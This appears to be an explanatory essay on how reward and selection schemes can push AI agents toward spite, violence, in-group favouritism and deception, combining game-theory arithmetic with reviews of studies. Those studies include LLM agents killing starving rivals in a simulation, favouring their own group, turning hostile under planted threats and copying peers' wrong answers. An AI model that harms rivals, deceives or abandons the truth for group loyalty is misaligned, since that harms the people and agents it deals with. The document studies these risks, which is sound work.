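If an agent gives up c to make one rival lose d, its own payoff falls by c and the average of the others falls by d/(n − 1). Its reward changes by d/(n − 1) − c, so the harm is worthwhile when

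c < d/(n − 1)

This is spite, which the kinship reward could not produce directly. Here each rival's payoff has a negative weight, −1/(n − 1).

With two agents, an agent improves its relative position if it gives up less than 10 to make its rival lose 10. With 20 agents, it must give up less than about 0.53, because the same harm lowers the average of the 19 others by only that much. The 18 bystanders get the same relative benefit from the harm without giving up anything.

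A large population offers no such protection against harm that affects all rivals at once. If an agent could spoil a food supply so that every rival lost 10, the average would fall by 10 however many rivals there were. Selecting only the top scorer can also remove the protection. The runner-up among 20 agents might then gain a great deal by sabotaging the leader, though it would gain nothing by harming the agent in last place.

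Agents also fight more over prizes when rewards are relative. The table below uses the same prize of 4 and injury loss of 10 as before. It assumes that agents meet in random pairs and that each meeting affects only those two agents' payoffs.

| Number of agents | Most worth paying to make one rival lose 10 | Stable share of hawks | Meetings with a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
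| 4 | 3.3 | 80% | 64% |
| 20 | 0.53 | 44% | 20% |
| Very many | Almost 0 | 40% | 16% |

With only two agents, the prospect of injury no longer deters either of them, because each is as likely to inflict the injury as to suffer it. An agent that gives way is certain to end up 4 behind its rival. Both should therefore fight, no matter how dangerous fighting becomes.

Competitive selection has produced unwanted aggression in poultry breeding. Trimmer and colleagues describe experiments in which breeders kept quail in groups and selected the individual birds that laid the most eggs. This also selected for aggressive birds, and the resulting groups did significantly worse than those bred by selecting whole groups.

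### Keeping spite out of training

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between advanced AI systems, worry that training could make an AI system want to harm others as an end in itself. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite as this desire, a narrower idea than spiteful behaviour. An agent that sabotages a rival to improve its relative score might stop once the score no longer depended on the rival, whereas an agent that wanted the rival to suffer would continue.

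Macé and colleagues think an AI system could develop a desire to harm others in four ways, one of which is through selection for relative fitness. If developers keep whichever agent scores highest, harming the others raises an agent's chance of being kept, so a desire to harm them would help it win. A system could also learn vengefulness by imitating people who retaliate when it doesn't benefit them, or become spiteful by misapplying what it has learned to new situations.

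The last way spite can raise an agent's fitness is by influencing others, who may give in if they believe the agent will fight no matter how badly it gets hurt. Maynard Smith and Price suggested a similar idea about animals. Male elephants periodically enter a state called musth, when they become dangerously aggressive and a dark fluid runs down their faces. Other elephants avoid them, which may raise their rank even after musth ends. This advantage depends on the signal being hard to fake, since otherwise every elephant could pretend to be in musth.

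Macé and colleagues are concerned about spite because it makes agents less averse to war. War destroys resources on both sides, which normally gives both a reason to settle, but a spiteful agent partly welcomes the other's losses. They also expect an advanced agent to protect its own preferences from change, so a preference formed in training could last.

Their most direct remedy is to select agents on absolute performance when the agents interact with one another. This would remove the incentive in the formula above, although it would not stop agents fighting over a valuable prize. They also suggest:

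- rewarding agents for benefiting others, to offset any reward for harming them
- searching for situations that provoke conflict and penalising spiteful responses
- replacing games in which one side's gain is the other's loss with tasks that teach the same skills
- removing games like hawk-dove, where a reputation for aggression makes others back down
- telling human demonstrators how to behave in interactions between agents, and filtering out spiteful examples.

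They think making AI systems less spiteful is only moderately more likely to help than to harm. A competitor might make worse offers to an AI system that shared human values if that system seemed less spiteful. They expect this effect to be small, partly because a competitor may not know how spiteful the system is. Developers would also need to distinguish spite from reasonable punishment, which an agent may need to deter attacks, and to show that their changes don't make systems less capable.

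Macé and colleagues think reducing spite would matter most in a system that developers had failed to align with their intentions, but developers might be unable to influence the goals of such a system. If early habits become lasting goals, developers would have to predict both the habits and the goals they produce. If only the final training objective matters, a less spiteful objective might help, but not if training tends to produce systems that hide other goals. The incentive to harm rivals follows arithmetically from relative fitness, but it is not yet known whether training on relative fitness produces a lasting wish to harm.

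### Attacks by starving language models

The hawk-dove game shows which behaviour would raise fitness, but an AI agent may not behave that way. Masumori and Ikegami tested eight language models in a world based on Sugarscape, a simulation in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. On their 30-by-30 grid, moving used two units of energy, staying still used one, and reaching a food source gave an agent 50. An agent with 150 units could reproduce. Agents could also send messages, give energy away, and kill one another for energy. They died when their energy ran out, but the prompt did not give them the goal of surviving.

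When food was plentiful, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents also attacked, mostly when they were sharing little. GPT-4.1-mini agents concentrated on reproducing. Scarcity was therefore not necessary for violence, but Masumori and Ikegami don't give attack rates for this condition, so we can't compare them with the rates under scarcity.

In the scarcity test, two agents started with 20 units of energy each and had no food. Masumori and Ikegami repeated the test after telling the agent, in an added sentence, that it was a player in a simulation game. In a separate experiment, they instructed agents to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps and warned them that crossing the poison in the way would soon kill them. The table shows how often each model attacked or shared in the scarcity test, and how often it obeyed the treasure instruction despite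 the poison.

| Model | Attacked | Shared energy | Attacked in a "game" | Obeyed despite poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

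When there was a safe path to the treasure, every model obeyed in all trials except GPT-4o-mini, which obeyed in half of them.

The rates are imprecise because they seem to come from only six trials per condition. Masumori and Ikegami don't state the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, and the averages and spreads they report for sharing also fit six. GPT-4o's fall from 83% to 17% would then mean five attacks became one. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the added sentence had no effect.

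Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the models have something like a survival instinct, probably absorbed from human writing. They take the fact that GPT-4o held back when the scenario was called a game as a sign that its attacks in the original version reflected a real instinct. But the added sentence about a game changed neither the energy nor the risk of death. A model continuing a familiar kind of story would also respond to that sentence, since two starving strangers suggest a survival thriller and players in a game suggest something lighter. The prompt encouraged models to treat the scenario as a story by describing the attack as killing and asking agents for their "thoughts and feelings", although Masumori and Ikegami found similar behaviour in preliminary tests with milder words for the attack. The other models' results don't settle which explanation is right, since Gemini 2.5 Pro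 attacked equally often in both versions and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking in the game. The paper's text describes Flash's behaviour the other way round.

The treasure experiment is stronger evidence against a single drive to survive. A model with such a drive should attack when starving and avoid the poison, but only GPT-4o usually did both. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed in half of its trials but crossed the poison every time it was told to. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison but gave away energy when it was starving. Avoiding the poison may not show a fear of death, because an agent might reasonably doubt that the person giving the instruction wanted it to die on the way.

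An attack would also have done little for an agent's survival, since taking 20 units from the other agent would keep the killer alive for at most another 20 steps unless more food appeared. The harm is the same whether the attacker had a drive or was following a story, but the distinction matters for predicting violence. An agent with a drive should respond to the real stakes, while one that continues stories may turn violent whenever the wording suggests it. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and the results may not hold for newer ones.

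### Selfish agents among hunter-gatherers

The hunter-gatherers simulated by Zhou and colleagues had a goal of reproducing. Some were universally moral. Reciprocal agents cared about those who would care about them in return, kin-focused agents cared only about their families, and selfish agents did not even feed their own children. These last three types could all use violence.

Zhou and colleagues ran the simulation 20 times, using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Each run began with eight agents, two of each type, and lasted up to 80 steps. No agent lived beyond age 20, so a type could last only if its members had children. Agents gathered plants, which were safe but limited, or hunted animals, which usually took several hunters. In the baseline, food was plentiful, agents could see one another's moral types, and they had two rounds of social interaction before each round of gathering or hunting.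 Each other setting changed one of these conditions. A type counted as surviving if any of its members were alive at the end, so several types could survive the same run.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish | No survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| High social cost (one social round) | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
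| Hidden moral types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Selfish agents did badly in every setting, but the ranking of the others is uncertain. Each setting had only four runs, so one different result could change which type leads. Zhou and colleagues argue that universal agents do best when it is hard to judge others, and say that these agents lead when social cost is high. But in their table, reciprocal agents survived 3 of the 4 runs with high social cost and universal agents survived 2, so only the setting with hidden types supports their argument. The baseline result is firmer, because kin-focused agents also survived most often when Zhou and colleagues repeated the baseline with two other language models.

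The killings happened when food was scarce. In one run, a selfish agent decided that the other selfish agent was its most dangerous competitor and attacked it at step 2, reducing its health from 20 to 14. The attacks continued for several rounds, but the victim never fought back and kept proposing joint hunts to the others, who ignored it. A kin-focused agent killed the victim at step 10. By step 15 a coalition had killed the original attacker, and both selfish agents had died without having children.

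Zhou and colleagues call this "self-purging", but the selfish agents only weakened each other, and agents of other types then killed them. A reciprocal agent had proposed eliminating both at step 1, before either had attacked anyone, because it could see that they were selfish. Violence in this run therefore worked quite well for the coalition but failed for the lone attacker, which had made an enemy of the only other agent of its type and had no allies when the others attacked it.

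The rules gave a lone attacker little to gain. A fight between equally strong agents had a 60% chance of success and took six health points from the victim, for an expected loss of 3.6, while the attacker lost one point. If only the attacker's health relative to the average of its seven rivals had mattered, the victim's expected loss would have been worth at most 3.6/7, or about 0.5 points, to the attacker. Removing a competitor for food could still have helped the attacker, but any surviving rival could then eat that food too. Robbery was only slightly better. It had the same chance of success and took three points from the victim, and the robber again lost one point, for an average gain of 0.8. Gathering plants could yield up to nine. An agent that robbed its hunting partners could also lose their help, which was worth much more than the robbery.

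Violence alone may not explain why the selfish type died out. Children began life with three health points and usually needed food from their parents, so selfish families might have died out even if they had been peaceful. Kin-focused agents were allowed to rob and kill outsiders but fed their young, and they survived 6 of the 8 baseline runs. The violence cannot be attributed to the goal of spreading genes either, because, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, individual agents were following their prompted moral types.

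### When violence defeats itself

Violence is most likely to raise an attacker's fitness when the attacker risks little or has little to lose. It risks little if it is much stronger than the victim or strikes before the victim can respond, and it has little to lose if it will die anyway without the prize. Allies reduce the risk further, as the coalition of hunter-gatherers showed. Violence tends to lower the attacker's fitness when injuries do more harm than the prize does good, when victims or witnesses can punish the attacker later, and when the attacker depends on others for something worth more than what it can steal.

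An attack may seem beneficial at the time but harm the attacker in the long run, and agents can't always learn from the damage soon enough. *Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies* reports simulations of the hawk-dove game in which the share of hawks usually settled at the predicted level. But when the prize was worth more than 90% of the injury cost, chance events eliminated the few remaining doves. The hawks then lost more from fighting than they gained from winning, and the population died out.

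Rewarding relative fitness makes violence more likely, because it can favour fighting even when everyone loses. If the winner of a fight gains 4 points and the injured loser loses 10, two agents rewarded for the difference between their scores would fight at every meeting and lose an average of 3 points each time. Neither would have any reason to stop, since the average difference between their scores would stay at zero. Rewarding each agent for its own score is a sensible first step for a designer who wants to avoid violence between a few competing agents, but it only helps if the loser of a fight loses more than the winner gains.

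## Optimising for group success and the treatment of outsiders

A designer could also try to prevent fighting by rewarding or selecting whole groups instead of individuals. Selecting whole groups worked better in the poultry experiments, but those groups were kept in separate cages and couldn't attack one another. Where groups can affect each other, a group can succeed by helping its own members or by harming members of other groups, and selection among groups may favour either.

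### Change within and between groups

For a population made up of groups of equal size, the Price equation splits into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(F/f̄, Z) + average of (F/f̄) × ΔZ

For each group, Z is the average value of the trait, F is the average fitness of the members, and ΔZ is the change in Z. The average fitness of the whole population is f̄. The first term covers change between groups and is positive when groups with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term covers change within groups and gives more weight to groups that leave more copies.

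Suppose a population has two groups of ten agents, one with eight altruists and the other with two. Each agent leaves 5 copies of itself plus 10 times the share of altruists in its group, but altruists leave one copy fewer because helping others reduces their own reproduction.

| | First group | Second group | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists at the start | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
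| Copies left by each altruist | 12 | 6 | |
| Copies left by each selfish agent | 13 | 7 | |
| Altruists in the next generation | 96 of 122 (78.7%) | 12 of 68 (17.6%) | 108 of 190 (56.8%) |

Altruists' share falls within both groups because each altruist leaves one fewer copy than its selfish groupmates. Their overall share still rises because the group with more altruists leaves almost 80% more copies than the other. In the equation, the between-group term adds 8.5 percentage points to the altruists' overall share and the within-group term subtracts 1.7, for a rise of 6.8.

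Altruists in this example lose only in comparison with their groupmates. A selfish agent that became an altruist would give up one copy but gain one back, because raising its group's share of altruists by a tenth gives every member one extra copy. Its nine groupmates would each gain a copy, so the group's total would rise by nine. If a designer rewarded every member for that total, the agent would have a clear reason to switch. A shared reward thus removes a conflict within the group that selection among groups has to overcome.

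Altruism also spreads only if the groups differ enough. If two altruists moved from the first group to the second and two selfish agents moved the other way, the groups would have six and four altruists, and the overall share would fall from 50% to 48.4%. With these payoffs, altruism spreads when differences between groups account for more than a tenth of the trait's variance. These differences account for 36% in the original groups but 4% after the move. This condition is a form of Hamilton's rule, r × b > c. Here b is the 10 extra copies an altruist brings its group in total, c is the one copy it gives up, and r measures how much more alike groupmates are than agents picked at random.

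Even large differences between groups help altruists only temporarily. If both groups keep growing by the same rule, the overall share of altruists peaks at about 70% after five generations. By then almost every agent descends from the first group, where the share of altruists is still falling, so the overall share starts to fall too. Altruism lasts only if something keeps renewing the differences, such as small numbers of similar agents leaving to found new groups.

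### Getting ahead by harming other groups

The between-group term divides each group's fitness by the population's average, so a group can do better on it by lowering the average. Suppose the first group raids the second, and the fighting leaves each raider with one fewer copy and each victim with four fewer. The population then leaves 140 copies instead of 190, but the first group's share rises from 64% to 80%. Altruists make up 65.7% of all the copies, compared with 56.8% without the raid. Altruism and any inherited tendency that led the first group to attack therefore spread faster, even though every agent leaves fewer copies.

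Whether such raids pay depends on how the designer scores the groups. Suppose a group has 12 points, its only rival has 14, and the group can choose between four options:

| Choice | Own score | Rival's score | Lead over rival | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 12 | 14 | −2 | Second |
| Improve its own farms | 13 | 14 | −1 | Second |
| Trade with the rival | 14 | 17 | −3 | Second |
| Burn the rival's crops | 11 | 10 | 1 | First |

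A group rewarded for its absolute score should trade, even though its rival gains more, while a group rewarded for its rank or its lead should burn the crops, even though it ends up poorer than if it had done nothing. A group already well ahead would not improve its rank by burning crops, but it could still extend its lead.

Groups have more to lose if the designer deletes the lower-scoring group and replaces it with copies of the other. Coming second then means extinction, so a group should accept almost any loss that lets it overtake its rival. If there are many groups and only the worst one is deleted, most groups have little reason to attack to save themselves. A group near the bottom does have a reason, but it only needs to push one other group below itself. Its best target may therefore be another weak group, which is less able to fight back than the leader.

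Absolute scoring removes the reward for pure destruction but not for theft. If the group could seize 3 points and leave its rival 4 worse off, it would finish on 15, more than it could get by trading. A designer could make trade the best choice again by rewarding the groups' combined score, which is 31 with trade and 25 with theft. But the rival would no longer be an outsider, since the objective would count its success in full.

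### Parochial altruism and war

*The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) argues that war between groups helped altruism spread among early humans. It defines altruism as benefiting other members of one's group while making oneself worse off, and parochialism as hostility towards people outside the group. A person can have either trait without the other, so the model has four types: parochial altruists, tolerant altruists, parochial non-altruists and tolerant non-altruists.

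Altruism and hostility to outsiders each seem to put an individual at a disadvantage. Altruists make sacrifices that benefit others, and hostile people miss out on peaceful dealings with outsiders. The combination can still succeed because each trait makes the other more useful. In an essay excerpted by Bownds (2008), Bowles suggests that parochial altruists provoked conflicts over scarce resources and also helped their groups win them. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *With Love Comes War*, the winners gained food and territory and so had more children like themselves. Tolerant altruists would have started few such conflicts, and hostile people unwilling to take risks for their group would have been poor at winning them. Choi and Bowles found that, under conditions likely around the end of the last ice age, neither trait could have lasted alone, but the two could have evolved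 together.

This result depends on what the model assumes about conflict and migration. Only parochial altruists fight, the side with more of them tends to win, and the winners' offspring replace the losing side's dead. War therefore adds to the between-group term. Some individuals also move to another group in each generation, which reduces that term by making the groups more alike. With little migration, altruism may not need war to spread. In the two-group example, the groups differed so much that altruism spread even before the raid. The simulated populations could settle into either a warlike state or a peaceful one dominated by tolerant non-altruists, who gained from exchange with outsiders.

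Bowles (2009), in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, considered whether wars between early human groups were deadly enough for selection to favour people who contributed to common projects at their own expense. He counts both defence and attacks on other groups among these projects. His evidence, as quoted by Collins in *Conflict and social evolution*, includes hunter-gatherer burials with smashed skulls and stone points embedded in bones. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, conflicts between early human groups caused up to ten times the share of deaths that Europe's wars did in the twentieth century. Bowles infers that the deaths and the genetic differences between groups were together large enough for selection to have this effect.

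The genetic differences were probably modest. Scientific American's *Love Thy Neighbor Evolved Out of Vicious Competition* reports that members of many living hunter-gatherer groups are slightly less related to one another than cousins are. First cousins have an r of 1/8, so a slightly lower value would be close to the 1/10 minimum in the two-group example. Frequent, deadly wars would make it easier for altruism to spread, because each altruist would benefit the group more.

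### Doubts about group selection

The Santa Fe Institute, where Bowles is a professor, acknowledges that most biologists who doubt that group selection produced human altruism think groups differ too little genetically. Collins also asks whether any society went as far as killing the women of a defeated group. If the victors instead took the women as wives, many of the losers' genes would have survived, and the groups would have become more alike.

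The history of war is uncertain too. In *Myths About the Evolution of War*, Glowacki calls war's role in human evolution one of the most contentious topics in the evolutionary sciences. Researchers who think war is ancient point to lethal violence between groups of chimpanzees, while those who think it is recent point to bonobos, which are equally close relatives of humans and have no record of such killings.

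The psychologist Steven Pinker objects more broadly in his essay *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012) that selection on genes and individuals already explains why people make sacrifices for their groups. They may expect help or a good reputation in return, and leaders often trick or force people into fighting. On this view, a soldier's death in battle is weak evidence that humans evolved to die for their group.

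Some of the dispute is only about description. In the two-group example, one person could attribute the spread of altruism to competition between groups and another to Hamilton's rule, and both would predict the same numbers. The factual disagreement is about how much real groups differed, how often they fought, and how thoroughly the winners replaced the losers.

These doubts matter less for AI systems, because a designer can create conditions that may have been rare in nature. If each group consists of identical copies and no agent changes group, all the variance lies between groups and relatedness (r) is 1. Selection then favours any act that helps the group more than it harms the agent. If the designer also replaces losing groups entirely, these acts could include attacks that selection would not have favoured among early humans.

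Evidence about modern people also suggests that loyalty to a group need not come with hostility to outsiders. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014) combined many experiments in *Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* and found that people cooperate more with members of their own group than with outsiders, mainly because they favour insiders. People did not treat outsiders clearly worse than strangers whose group they didn't know. Favouritism can still harm outsiders when resources are scarce, but a group that shares generously among its members will not necessarily attack its neighbours.

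### Group labels, stakes and norms in language models

Language models learn from human writing, which often expresses group loyalty, so LLM agents might favour their own group even if nobody rewards them for it. Psychologists test people for this bias by sorting them into arbitrary groups and asking them to divide points between others. Wang, Gu and colleagues gave the same task to 64 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026).

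Each agent chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two recipients. Option 7 treated the recipients equally, and lower numbers favoured the first recipient, who was the insider whenever the two came from different groups. Wang and colleagues also varied how much an outsider lost for each point that the insider gained. The agents chose these options on average:

| Outsider's loss per point gained by insider | Two insiders | Insider and outsider, all agents | Insider and outsider, outsiders described as human |
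|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 | 6.78 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| About 1 | 6.84 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| About ½ | 6.78 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

The agents clearly favoured their own group when the outsiders were also agents, and the bias grew over repeated trials. It was strongest when favouring an insider did the least damage. The average choice was then close to option 3, which gives the insider 11 points and takes 10 from the outsider. Some of this may reflect a preference for a larger total, since option 3 adds 1 point overall while option 7 removes 4. But agents did not choose the larger total when both recipients belonged to the same group, so group membership seems to have mattered.

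The bias disappeared when the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human. Wang and colleagues think the models have learned a norm of treating humans fairly that applies only while they believe they are dealing with humans, and the bias did return when the researchers tampered with that belief. No humans took part, and all the agents ran on one small model. The agents dividing the points also had nothing to lose, because they could not keep any.

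Chen (2026) argues in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* that free choices of this kind exaggerate the effect of a group label. Chen tested 15 OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claude models, usually in societies of eight agents with two arbitrary groups. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between an insider and an outsider. The agents then made separate decisions, some with an option to keep points for themselves. Chen measured favouritism as the points given to the insider minus those given to the outsider.

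When agents could not keep points for themselves, twelve of the OpenAI models showed strong favouritism based on the label alone, with a median of about 6 points. The median fell to about 2 when agents could keep points, partly because an agent that keeps four points has only six left to divide unequally. In this second condition, however, experience of the ten rounds added about 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. The agents extended this favouritism to strangers with the same labels.

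To find out what the agents were learning, Chen replaced the real rounds with invented records. In one, each group favoured itself. In another, the agent's own group favoured outsiders. The table gives results for five of the models, with negative numbers where agents favoured outsiders:

| Model | Label only, giving free | Label only, giving costly | Added by ten real rounds, giving costly | Record of groups favouring themselves | Record of own group favouring outsiders |
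|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 3.77 | 5.97 | −5.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 7.75 | 8.96 | −9.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 5.61 | −6.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 5.74 | −5.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.83 | −3.23 |

All 15 OpenAI models favoured outsiders after seeing their own group do so, which is hard to explain if they have a fixed loyalty to that group. Chen concludes that the agents copy the behaviour they observe. GPT-6 Astra looked impartial in the real rounds because it began by splitting points evenly and so never saw an uneven split. When given a record of favouritism, it copied that too. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards outsiders more readily than favouritism towards insiders.

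An individual's reputation could also outweigh group membership. When an insider had been stingy to the agent and an outsider had been generous, the 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, at least when the labels were hidden. The size of all these effects depends on the prompt's wording, and one rewording removed the effect of experience on several smaller models.

Chen's results suggest that early behaviour matters a great deal in a population of LLM agents. If a few rounds of competition between groups lead some agents to favour insiders, others may copy them even after the competition ends. Copying could also spread fair treatment. However, the agents could not take points away from anyone, and giving an outsider fewer points is not an attack.

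### Threats and false answers

Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, measured hostility directly in a simulated town of 25 LLM agents. Each agent had a job and a personality, and the researchers split the agents into two arbitrary groups. Over three simulated days, they kept adding statements to each agent's perceptions and memories about whether the other group threatened the agent's own group. The statements either asserted or denied a realistic threat (to the group's safety and resources) and either asserted or denied a symbolic threat (to its values and traditions). The researchers ran each of the four combinations ten times.

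Realistic and symbolic threats both increased hostile acts, but the estimated effect of a realistic threat was about twice as large (0.33 against 0.16 on a logarithmic scale). A symbolic threat added almost no hostility when agents already believed in a realistic one. Agents were less hostile in the hour after more peaceful contact with the other group. But the researchers did not control who met whom, so calmer circumstances might explain both the peaceful contact and the lower hostility.

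The agents had not discovered any threat themselves, and they were compared with agents who repeatedly read that there was no threat. The count of hostile acts included hateful and aggressive behaviour as well as violence, and another language model classified the acts. In one example, an agent interrupted a discussion to denounce the other group and describe a plan to dismantle it.

The choice of model matters even more. Abdurahman and colleagues used Mistral Small because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 either showed no hostility in preliminary tests or refused to produce any. Their experiment therefore shows what makes a relatively unrestricted model hostile, but not how often agents in general would become hostile. Chen's results also suggest that models differ. After five rounds in which the other group excluded, blamed and robbed an agent's group, some models favoured insiders more and others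 favoured them less.

Abdurahman and colleagues had to plant the belief that another group was a threat, but a contest between groups could lead agents to form it themselves. If a designer deletes the lowest-scoring group, a rival group really does threaten the others' survival, and an agent that understood the rules could work this out. The town experiment suggests that such a belief makes some models more hostile, even when their instructions don't reward hostility.

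Group loyalty can affect what agents believe as well as how they treat others. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a persona, a question and the answers of two peers, one with a similar persona and one with a different one. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B on several sets of questions.

When both peers gave wrong answers, agents that had first answered correctly were more likely to adopt the more similar peer's mistake. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, the gap for GPT-4o was 4.3 percentage points when the two peers were almost equally similar to it, and 20.8 points when they differed most in similarity. In the second case, GPT-4o answered 87% of questions correctly when the more similar peer was right and 58% when the other peer was. When the peers were almost equally similar, the figures were 73% and 72%.

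Lei and colleagues interpret this as loyalty overriding the truth, but the agents may also have taken similarity as a sign of competence. In one of the sample prompts, a software engineer who values logic hears from an analytical data scientist and an artist who prefers intuition. It might be reasonable to trust the data scientist more on many exam questions. Hiding the personas nearly eliminated the bias, but it also hid any clues about expertise. Telling agents to judge answers by their accuracy alone reduced the bias more than two longer reasoning exercises did. Whichever explanation is right, a group of similar agents could repeat one another's mistake while ignoring an outsider who had the right answer.

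### Training on group success

None of these language-model experiments trained models on group fitness or selected them by it. The researchers gave existing models a group label, a history, a threat or a persona, and recorded how the models behaved. The bias must therefore come from earlier training and from the prompts. It is unknown whether a reward for group success would strengthen the bias, turn it into attacks, or weaken it by teaching agents to trade. It is also unknown whether agents would apply what they learned about rival groups to people.

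The grid-world agents of Abrantes and colleagues are a closer example because they learned from a reward for family success, but they were small neural networks with no knowledge of human groups.

Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one language model in a world where groups can trade, steal from one another and burn one another's crops. They would reward some copies for their own score, others for their group's absolute score, and others for their group's rank. They would need to measure favouritism before training, because models differ so much at the start. If crop burning became common only among the copies rewarded for rank, the scoring rule would be the likely cause.

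The researchers could then move the trained agents to a setting where burning crops gains them nothing and some of the outsiders are people. If the agents kept burning crops there, the training would have produced a habit or a desire that persists without the reward.

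## When deceiving others raises fitness

Unlike burning a rival's crops, a lie has no effect unless its target believes it. Targets harmed by believing lies tend to become more sceptical, so deception usually raises fitness less as it becomes more common. How common it can get depends mainly on how much a mistake harms the target and how easily the target can check the claim.

### Why lies depend on honest signals

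Beetle daisies have spots that resemble female bee flies. Males looking for a mate visit the spots and pollinate the flowers. *Catch me if you can* gives this as an example of deception without intention. If a male avoided everything resembling a female to keep from being fooled, he would never mate, so he does better to keep approaching such shapes as long as enough of them are real females.

Suppose an agent sees a signal that there is food nearby. Following a true signal brings it 4 units of fitness, following a false one costs it 6, and ignoring the signal brings nothing. If a share p of signals is true, following one brings on average

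4p − 6(1 − p)

This is positive when p is greater than 0.6, so belief pays while over 60% of signals are true. For a gain of G and a loss of L, the required share is L/(G + L), which varies a great deal with the stakes:

| Gain from following a true signal | Loss from following a false one | Belief pays if the share of true signals is above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 60% |
| 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 95 | 5 | 5% |

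The last row might describe an alarm call. An animal that ignores a true alarm may die, while one that flees from a false alarm loses a few seconds of feeding. Fleeing could therefore be the better response even if false alarms greatly outnumbered true ones.

Receivers can often check a signal before they act on it. When checking is easy, it can make deception rare, but it is unlikely to eliminate it. In the original example, suppose that checking lowers a receiver's fitness by 0.6 and always exposes a false signal. Checking avoids an average loss of 6(1 − p), so it is worthwhile when more than 10% of signals are false. Receivers should therefore start checking long before they stop listening, which would keep false signals at around 10%. If lies became rarer than that, receivers would no longer benefit from checking and would do it less, so lying would raise fitness again.

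None of this explains why anyone sends true signals. If liars always did better than honest senders, they would multiply until receivers no longer benefited from believing the signal, and it would then be useless to everyone.

### What keeps signals honest

Shared interests are the simplest reason for honesty. A bird whose relatives are feeding nearby gains little by misleading them about a hawk. When interests conflict, a signal can still be honest if faking it would do the signaller more harm than good, an idea biologists call costly signalling.

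For example, suppose an animal gains 5 units of fitness if its display makes a rival back down, but displaying also lowers a strong animal's fitness by 2 and a weak animal's by 8. A strong animal gains 3 overall by displaying and a weak one would lose 3, so only strong animals display, and rivals can safely believe them. The signal's honesty depends on how much displaying harms a weak animal. If displaying didn't harm a strong animal at all, the signal would still be honest as long as it lowered a weak animal's fitness by more than 5.

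Punishment can have the same effect. A liar that gains 5 but then has a 50% chance of losing 12 is worse off by 1 on average. Punishment matters for language models because a model needs roughly as many tokens to claim falsely that it can finish a job in two weeks as to claim it truthfully, so only the consequences of the false claim can leave the liar worse off.

Many signals are partly honest. Low-ranking chimpanzees under attack give distress calls that exaggerate the severity of the attack if the audience includes an animal that outranks their attacker, according to *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse*. In a classic anecdote from the same paper, a young baboon near adults with attractive food gave distress calls although nobody had attacked it.

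Exaggeration can become universal without fooling anyone. If every caller sounds twice as distressed as it is, listeners can learn to discount the calls by half. A caller that reported its distress accurately would then get too little help, so no caller has a reason to stop exaggerating.

### How cooperation rewards deception

Animals and people often cooperate only with those who cooperate in return. This discourages cheating, but it also gives cheats a reason to look cooperative. *The evolution of deception* builds its models on this idea, treating a deceptive agent as one that appears to cooperate but does not. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) worked out when such agents can spread.

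In their model, pairs of individuals play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Conditional cooperators try to help only those who help others. Honest defectors never help and do not hide it, while tactical deceivers never help but pay a cost to conceal this. McNally and Jackson illustrate the model with a benefit of 1.5 to the recipient of help and a cost of 0.5 to the helper. Conditional cooperators also help undisguised defectors 20% of the time by mistake. With an invented cost of 0.1 for deception, a rare individual in a population of conditional cooperators would earn:

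| Strategy | Share of encounters in which it receives help | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 100% | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 |
| Honest defector | 20% | 0.3 |
| Deceiver whose disguise works 50% of the time | 60% | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Deceiver whose disguise works 80% of the time | 84% | 1.26 − 0.1 = 1.16 |

Deceivers die out if their disguise works only half the time. If it works 80% of the time, they replace the cooperators entirely. The disguise then lowers their fitness without any benefit, because no cooperators are left to exploit. Honest defectors, who don't use a disguise, therefore replace them.

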